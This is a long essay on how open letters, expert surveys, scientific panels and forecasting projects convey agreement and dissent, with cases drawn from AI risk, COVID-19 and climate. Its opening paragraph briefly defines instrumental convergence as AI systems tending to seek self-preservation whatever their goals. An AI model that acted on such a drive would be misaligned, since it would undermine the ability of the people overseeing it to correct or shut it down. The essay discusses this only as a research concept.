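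Field suggests that some sceptics don't know the research on AI safety. Of the experts surveyed, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. People who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. It could also be that people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Only about 10% of the people contacted responded, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

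### An average of 272 experts

A more recent survey received much more press coverage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

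The experts estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions. Their average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, including 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, affordable precautions, these two estimates fell to about 12%.

Saeri and colleagues write that the experts behind these averages "diverge sharply" on how likely catastrophic outcomes are, especially for risks without historical precedents, such as AI that pursues the wrong goals. An average of 21.5% could mean that every expert's estimate is close to that figure, or that three quarters of them think the chance is 5% and the rest think it is 71%. The published margin of error, 16.9–26.4%, does not show which is true because it describes uncertainty about the average rather than how far apart the experts are.

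The experts also disagreed about what to worry about. When each chose three main concerns, only 26.8% selected the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks. They agreed more about responsibility. For most risks, they thought governments and the developers of general-purpose AI should do the most. These experts could honestly have signed a joint statement about who should act, but not one giving a single figure for the danger.

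Some of the news coverage made the group sound united. Semafor wrote that the 272 experts "thought" 18 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, which presents an average as everyone's opinion. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", but a purely financial disaster would also have met the survey's definition.

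The choice of experts matters too. Some of the 272 had nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues accept that such people may be unusually worried. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting tournament that included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, covers a mid-2026 survey in which both kinds of forecaster agreed on a milder question, that AI will more likely than not cause a major harmful event by 2050.

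### The *Lancet* letter on the origin of COVID-19

A joint letter can discourage people from voicing doubts, as one did during the COVID-19 pandemic. On 19 February 2020, *The Lancet* published a letter from 27 scientists supporting colleagues in China. The signatories condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin" and wrote that scientists "overwhelmingly conclude" that the virus came from wildlife. They declared no competing interests.

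Peter Daszak, who drafted the letter, ran EcoHealth Alliance, a US non-profit that had passed federal grant money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for research on bat coronaviruses. If the virus had leaked from a laboratory, that institute was the obvious candidate. In emails that the campaign group US Right to Know later obtained, Daszak discussed leaving his name and those of two collaborators off the letter to "maximize an independent voice". Of the three, only Daszak eventually signed.

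*The Lancet* published a fuller disclosure of Daszak's interests in June 2021, sixteen months after the letter. In the meantime, many journalists and scientists had treated the idea of a laboratory accident as a conspiracy theory. The letter probably contributed to this, as did Donald Trump's enthusiasm for the idea. Alina Chan, a biologist who wanted an investigation, said that scientists had been afraid of being associated with Trump or of helping racists. Doubters who stayed silent for that reason made the consensus look stronger than it was.

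In May 2021, eighteen scientists wrote in *Science* that both a natural origin and a laboratory accident remained possible. Peter Palese, who had signed the *Lancet* letter, also called for a thorough investigation. Daszak's interests do not make the letter's conclusion false, and many virologists still think the virus spread to people from animals. But the late disclosure gave people who suspected a leak a reason to distrust scientists who had nothing to do with the letter.

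### Two rival statements on lockdowns

In October 2020 scientists published two opposing statements about pandemic policy. Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard wrote the Great Barrington Declaration at the American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank. They argued for "focused protection", which meant shielding old and vulnerable people while everyone else returned to normal life and built up immunity through infection. Anyone could sign online, and the list of medical signatories soon included a fake name, "Dr Johnny Bananas".

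Ten days later, 80 researchers replied in *The Lancet* with the John Snow Memorandum, a letter whose title began with "Scientific consensus". They called the plan "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence", partly because nobody knew how to isolate so many vulnerable people.

Thousands more scientists signed each text, so politicians on either side could point to a long list of experts. Neither list showed what proportion of epidemiologists held each view. John Ioannidis, a critic of lockdowns, reported in 2022 that both lists included many highly cited scientists, and that the memorandum's leading signatories had far more Twitter followers than the other text's. The two camps also left little room for scientists in between, such as those who wanted to keep schools open but close bars.

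The declaration reached the US government the day after publication, when its authors met the health secretary, Alex Azar. The Trump administration already disliked lockdowns, so any effect the declaration had on policy is hard to separate from that. The growing number of hospital patients is enough to explain England's second lockdown, which began three weeks after the memorandum appeared.

The dispute lasted much longer than the policies. In a private email that October, Francis Collins, the director of the US National Institutes of Health, called the declaration's authors "fringe epidemiologists" and asked for a "devastating published take down" of their argument. The email became public in 2021, and the authors' supporters cited it as evidence that officials had suppressed debate. In 2025 Bhattacharya took over Collins's former job. The memorandum's case was strong, particularly as vaccines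 arrived within two months, but Collins's email made it look as if officials had enforced the consensus.

### The Oregon Petition

Campaigners can also use signatures to exaggerate disagreement. In 1998 the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small private organisation, began collecting names for a petition against the Kyoto Protocol. Signatories declared there was no convincing evidence that greenhouse gases would cause catastrophic warming. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote the covering letter, and the organisers enclosed an article laid out like a paper in the academy's journal. The academy said publicly that it had nothing to do with the petition.

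The list eventually contained more than 31,000 names, and an early version included the name of one of the Spice Girls. A bachelor's degree in a scientific subject was enough to qualify. More than ten million Americans had one, so only about 0.3% of those eligible had signed. The organisers counted only 39 climatologists among the signatories.

In 2001 *Scientific American* sampled 30 signatories who claimed a doctorate in a field related to climate, and identified 26 of them. Eleven still agreed with the petition, six said they would no longer sign, and three did not remember it. The others had died or did not reply.

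The petition cannot have caused the US Senate's opposition to a treaty like Kyoto, because the senators had voted to oppose one the year before. But it gave opponents of climate policy a number to quote for the next two decades. Researchers testing messages about the scientific consensus have also used the petition as the competing false claim.

### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

In 2013 the philosopher Boaz Miller proposed a way to distinguish knowledge from mere agreement. People may agree because they share a bias or a common enemy, so an outsider should ask whether knowledge is the best explanation for the agreement. Miller thinks that it probably is if three conditions hold:

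- The experts use the same standards of evidence and mean the same things by their words.
- Several different kinds of evidence appear to support the conclusion.
- The experts come from varied social backgrounds, so that one group's interests or prejudices are unlikely to explain their agreement.

The consensus that humans are warming the planet does well on all three. Physicists can measure how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, other scientists find the expected warming in the oceans and the air, and researchers from rival countries accept the result. The pause letter does badly on shared meaning because its signatories wanted very different things. The *Lancet* letter had signatories from several countries, but they had little evidence about the virus's origin so early in the pandemic.

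Miller's conditions apply to individual claims rather than whole letters. AI experts who disagree about extinction may still know that current models can find security flaws, because they can define the task precisely and several teams can test it. An official would also struggle to check the conditions from a list of signatures, which leaves out the signatories' evidence and what they thought the words meant.

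John Beatty and Alfred Moore argued in 2010 that scientists should not aim for unanimity. In their view, a group's authority comes from how well it has debated a question. Pressure to agree encourages people to hide their objections, and outsiders then cannot tell whether anyone raised them. If a respected minority remains, outsiders can see that the majority had to answer serious opponents. Beatty and Moore suggest that the minority, having had a fair hearing, can accept the result as the group's position without believing it.

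This reason for valuing dissent differs from Finnur Dellsén's, which was that dissenters show that experts are free to think for themselves. It also depends on a real debate. Most signatories of the pause letter never discussed its wording with the drafters, so a few public critics could not have shown that the group had considered the critics' objections. Similarly, mailing in a card did not make the Oregon Petition's signatories participants in the climate panel's debates.

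### The danger of waiting for agreement

Too much attention to disagreement can delay action that the evidence already justifies. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". The company could put off regulation by keeping the safety of cigarettes in question, without proving that they were safe. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway found that a few of the scientists involved in the tobacco dispute later cast doubt on the evidence about acid rain, the ozone hole and climate change. One was Seitz, who managed a medical research programme for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds before he promoted the Oregon Petition.

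Experts can also disagree about how likely a disaster is and still honestly agree about what to do. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $100 billion. The measure is worth buying if the disaster is more than 2% likely. An expert who puts the chance at 3% and another who puts it at 60% can both sign a letter supporting the measure. An official who waits for them to agree on a number would be making a mistake.

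This is the best defence of *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked only for tools, but it is weaker for expensive requests. If the measure cost $10 billion, the disaster would have to be more than 20% likely to justify it, and the expert at 3% should refuse to sign. An official considering a halt to frontier training would therefore need to know much more about how much experts disagree than one deciding whether to pay for monitoring tools.

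## Ways to publish agreement and disagreement together

The organisers of a joint statement can keep a common text and still show officials where its supporters disagree. In a hypothetical example, twelve organisations agree that AI companies should have to report safety incidents to the government, but disagree about whether companies should need a licence to release a frontier model. Five support licensing, four oppose it, and three would accept it only for models that cost more than $1 billion to train. The organisations could write in three ways to a legislator who is drafting a bill on both subjects.

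| Format | What she learns about incident reporting | What she learns about licensing | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common letter | All twelve want it | Nothing | 1 page |
| Twelve separate submissions | Nine ask for it, using four definitions of an incident, and three write only about licensing | All twelve positions, if she reads everything | 120 pages |
| Shared core with separate annexes | All twelve want it, with one definition and one deadline | All three positions, with reasons | 7 pages |

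After reading the common letter, the legislator might assume that all twelve would support her licensing clause, or that none would. She would underestimate support for incident reporting if she read the separate submissions, but they have room for details that a short annex would leave out, such as an insurer's figures on past claims. The core and annexes would show her a possible compromise. If the five supporters of licensing settled for a rule covering only the most expensive models, eight of the twelve organisations would back it.

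The organisations would have to negotiate the core, as they would a common letter, and also write the annexes. The annexes would give opponents of licensing something to quote, because a lobbyist could truthfully say that even supporters of incident reporting are divided on licensing. Organisations that care mainly about incident reporting may therefore prefer the common letter, although the annexes would be more useful to the legislator.

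### The International AI Safety Report

Expert panels can record disagreement in a similar way. After the Bletchley Park summit, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair an international report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out rules for handling disagreement. Countries and international organisations nominate an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. If its members cannot agree, the chair, Yoshua Bengio, decides what the text will say, and members who still object can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. In the interim version, for example, Ireland's nominee worried that the language made humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever people did.

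Governments do not approve the text of the International AI Safety Report, so no single country can block a sentence, unlike in the climate panel's summaries. But governments can also more easily ignore a text they have not approved. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the second edition does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, or even of Bengio. The edition's list of countries with a nominee includes China but not the United States.

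Bengio and colleagues also describe disagreements among experts outside the project. Knott's *2025 AI Safety Report* quotes the first edition as saying that experts variously support the possibility of AI advancing slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. This is honest, but it gives officials little to plan with. For the second edition, Bengio and colleagues added more specific scenarios and forecasts from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Forecasting Research Institute. They also narrowed the subject to risks from the most capable AI, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, so officials worried about discrimination now have to look elsewhere.

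Governments have mostly used the report by circulating it. National nominees are supposed to promote the findings at home, ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords to the second edition, and the Australian government published it on a departmental website. The group that advised Governor Newsom on AI cited the first edition, and California's SB 53 drew on that group's advice. But the group used many other sources, so it is hard to tell how much the safety report contributed to the law.

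### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with a mandate to document both consensus and disagreement. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed its 40 members, whom the UN had selected from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The vote was 117 to 2, with Paraguay and the United States against.

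The American representative called the UN's AI panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Ukraine abstained because it suspected that the Russian nominee had a conflict of interest. Britain voted in favour but urged the panel's members to agree on a procedure for managing differences of opinion and to publish it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had already proposed notes of dissent and two-thirds votes.

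In a preliminary report published on 1 July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its findings as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. The report does not identify members who disagreed or the points they disputed. Readers therefore know that some of the 40 members may have reservations about any given sentence, but not how many do.

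The journalist Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, told reporters that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to a United Nations transcript. She said that when 40 scientists have to agree, they move towards the centre, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. Critics of the climate panel's sea-level projections had complained about the same tendency. An official who hears this explanation can allow for the tendency, but someone who reads only the report may take its minimum level of concern as the panel's best estimate.

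The panel lists questions it cannot yet answer, including whether AI's effect on individual tasks will raise productivity across whole economies. It also reports conflicting evidence on jobs. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment or wages. The panel takes this as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions, though differences between the studies could also explain the contrast. Because the panel reports both results, officials can see a disagreement that an average would have hidden.

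The two chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Bengio and Ressa, went further in their own names than the panel's report did. In the panel's press release, Bengio warned that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, and Ressa wrote that humanity will not realise AI's promised gains if it continues on its present course. The report made no recommendations, which Bengio said would politicise the panel's work and make it harder to provide scientific evidence. At the launch, António Guterres drew his own lesson for governments from the report, "do not wait".

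The panel left out recommendations but still drew political criticism. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the panel's definition of AI, which describes machine systems that perceive, learn and act but does not mention the people who build them. He thinks this wording makes companies seem less responsible, although he approves of a passage elsewhere that blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions. With no record of the panel's discussion, outsiders cannot tell whether any member raised the same objection.

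Governments discussed the report in Geneva a few days after its release. The panel's September brief on the Hugging Face breach is unlikely to have caused the 22-country declaration of the same day, because the countries must have negotiated most of their text before the brief came out.

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report are also less independent of each other than they look. Bengio leads both, and two of the safety report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the UN panel. The panel cites the safety report for one of its main ideas, the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on weak evidence or risk acting too late. When the two reports agree, officials should not treat them as two independent findings.

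### Publishing forecasts instead of signatures

Researchers can also publish the range of expert opinion without a common text. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began doing this for AI and described its method in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. It plans to collect monthly forecasts for three years from over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In the early results, experts expected AI to have large effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast and how large these effects would be.

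The institute chooses whom to invite before anyone knows their answers, so its survey, unlike a signed statement, does not select people for agreeing with a text, although those who accept may still be unusual. Some questions are also resolved within a year or two, so researchers can check who forecast well. Those people may deserve more of an official's attention on questions about 2040, though accuracy on short forecasts does not guarantee accuracy on long ones.

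The Forecasting Research Institute can also measure changes of opinion by asking the same question again. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040. Successive open letters cannot measure changes of opinion in this way, because their wording and signatories both change.

The institute combines individual answers into pooled distributions, which can hide whether experts disagree with each other or are each uncertain. Suppose half of the experts are certain that AI will automate most AI research in 2028 and the other half are certain that it will happen in 2040. The pooled distribution gives each year a 50% chance, just as it would if every expert thought the two years equally likely. In the first case, an official should ask each half what it knows that the other doesn't. In the second, nobody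 claims to know which year is right, and the official may have to plan for both. The official needs to see the individual forecasts to tell these cases apart.

The wording of questions can also mislead people. In one question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios as the closest match to actual AI progress, but it at first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. A panellist might give 70% to a slow-progress scenario either because they are sure that progress will be ambiguous and 70% of the panel will call it slow, or because they see a 70% chance of progress so slow that everybody will agree. Readers pointed out the error and the institute corrected its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

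Summaries can lose detail too. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment complained that a blog post about the February 2026 survey made superforecasters sound "bullish" about AI beating them at forecasting, although the full report was more nuanced. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in whether people expect AI to beat them. But readers could check the blog post against the full report, whereas most open letters come with no fuller record.

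Forecasts also put less pressure on governments than letters do. A panellist who gives a 20% chance of disaster has not asked anyone to prevent it, and legislators can't tell from the forecast which law the panellist would support.

### Signed comments beside a short statement

*Pacing the Frontier* made one common request and let signatories add their own comments. When 1,171 people had signed, its website had 76 comments, about one for every fifteen signatories. The commenters wrote in a personal capacity, so their employers did not have to approve of what they said.

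Their reasons differ more than the joint statement suggests. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, wanted much better coordination to avoid catastrophic harm. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, writing as a foreign national, thought American support was vital to the liberties of the free world. Laura Weidinger, also at Google, wanted assurances that AI would serve the public interest. John Schulman hoped companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved, which goes beyond the government support requested in the statement.

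An official planning a hearing could use these comments to choose witnesses with different concerns. They are much less useful for measuring opinion, because more than 90% of the signatories wrote nothing and the rest did not all answer the same question. The website also has no comments from employees who refused to sign. The organisers could have measured opinion better by asking every signatory one or two multiple-choice questions, such as whether they would support slowing down now, and publishing the totals. Answering would have taken less than a minute, but the questions might have discouraged people who signed because the text did not require them to take a side.

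### SAGE and Independent SAGE

Experts can also form a second group that advises in public alongside the official one. In emergencies, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) gives British ministers a single source of coordinated scientific advice, according to the Institute for Government's *Scientific Advisory Group on Emergencies (SAGE)*. A single source prevents government departments from acting on contradictory advice, but outsiders may not learn what its members disagreed about.

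During the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, the government kept SAGE's minutes and list of members secret. In April 2020, the press reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had attended its meetings. David King, a former government chief scientific adviser, then set up Independent SAGE, which held its first meeting in public on 4 May. The government published the names of most SAGE members the same day. King's group may have sped this up, but the press had been demanding the names for weeks, and the chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, had long favoured publishing them.

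The two groups disagreed less than their rivalry suggested. In Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023), a member of Independent SAGE wrote that its advice was "largely in line with SAGE" and that its purpose was to communicate science openly. Some people belonged to both groups, including the psychologist Susan Michie, who sat on SAGE's behavioural sub-group, so agreement between them was weaker evidence than agreement between two groups with no members in common.

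Independent SAGE's members were freer to criticise the government. According to Clarke's *Covid-19’s rebel scientists*, several of them signed a letter in *The Lancet* before England lifted its last restrictions in July 2021, calling the plan "a dangerous and unethical experiment". The government went ahead anyway. *The UK Government’s COVID-19 Policy* describes this as a familiar trade-off, in which insiders keep their access by advising on policies they may not support, while outsiders can criticise policies they were unable to influence.

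Publishing the official advice may have put more pressure on ministers than the second group did. On 21 September 2020, SAGE advised the government to consider a short lockdown, but ministers chose milder measures. SAGE's minutes came out on 12 October, and the next day Keir Starmer, the leader of the opposition, called for a short lockdown. The government resisted until the end of the month, when hospital admissions were much higher. The minutes gave Starmer a strong argument, but the rising admissions better explain the change of policy.

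A second group also has drawbacks. Journalists and the public can easily confuse two bodies with nearly the same name, and a minister who dislikes the official advice may find unofficial advice that suits them better.

### Whether officials will pick the advice they like

In *Keep it complex* (2010), the science policy researcher Andy Stirling argued that experts should give "plural and conditional" advice instead of reducing uncertain knowledge to a single recommendation. Plural advice sets out several reasonable interpretations of the evidence, and conditional advice explains which assumptions and values lead to each one. In the example of the twelve organisations, the annexes are plural because they contain three positions. They would also be conditional if, for instance, the opponents of licensing wrote that exempting small developers would change their minds.

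Stirling cites 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave precise results with little or no uncertainty, but equally respectable studies differed by several orders of magnitude. Together, they could support almost any ranking of the technologies. An official who saw only one study would have thought the question far more settled than it was.

An official who receives several recommendations can choose the most convenient one, as happened with the rival ozone assessments of the early 1980s. Stirling replies that a single definitive answer is even easier to manipulate, because politicians can pressure the experts before publication and then use the result to justify a decision or avoid blame. He admits that plural advice is "not immune", but thinks it makes political pressure easier to see.

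In 1999, he and his colleagues mapped how different advisers judged genetically modified crops. Civil servants told him the results would be "absolutely no use" in making policy, but when he presented them to Mo Mowlam, the minister responsible, she liked having the alternatives laid out. He also took part in a 2003 government review of these crops that openly discussed gaps in knowledge and divergent views. He thought supporters and critics worked together better because neither side had to win. But the review's minutes also recorded covert attempts to damage his career, and the government had not repeated this approach by 2010.

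These cases show that plural advice is possible and that at least one minister welcomed it, but not that it led to better decisions. Stirling was also judging projects he had worked on himself. His other example, the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, publishes its members' different views on interest rates and the reasons for them. But the committee sets the rate itself by vote, so disagreement among its members does not let a politician choose the most convenient opinion.

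It is harder for officials to cite only the views that suit them when experts publish their differences in one document. The rival ozone assessments were separate publications, so a government could cite one and ignore the rest. If a legislator quoted only the four opponents of licensing, anyone who looked up the quotation would also find the annex by the three other organisations that supported a limited version.
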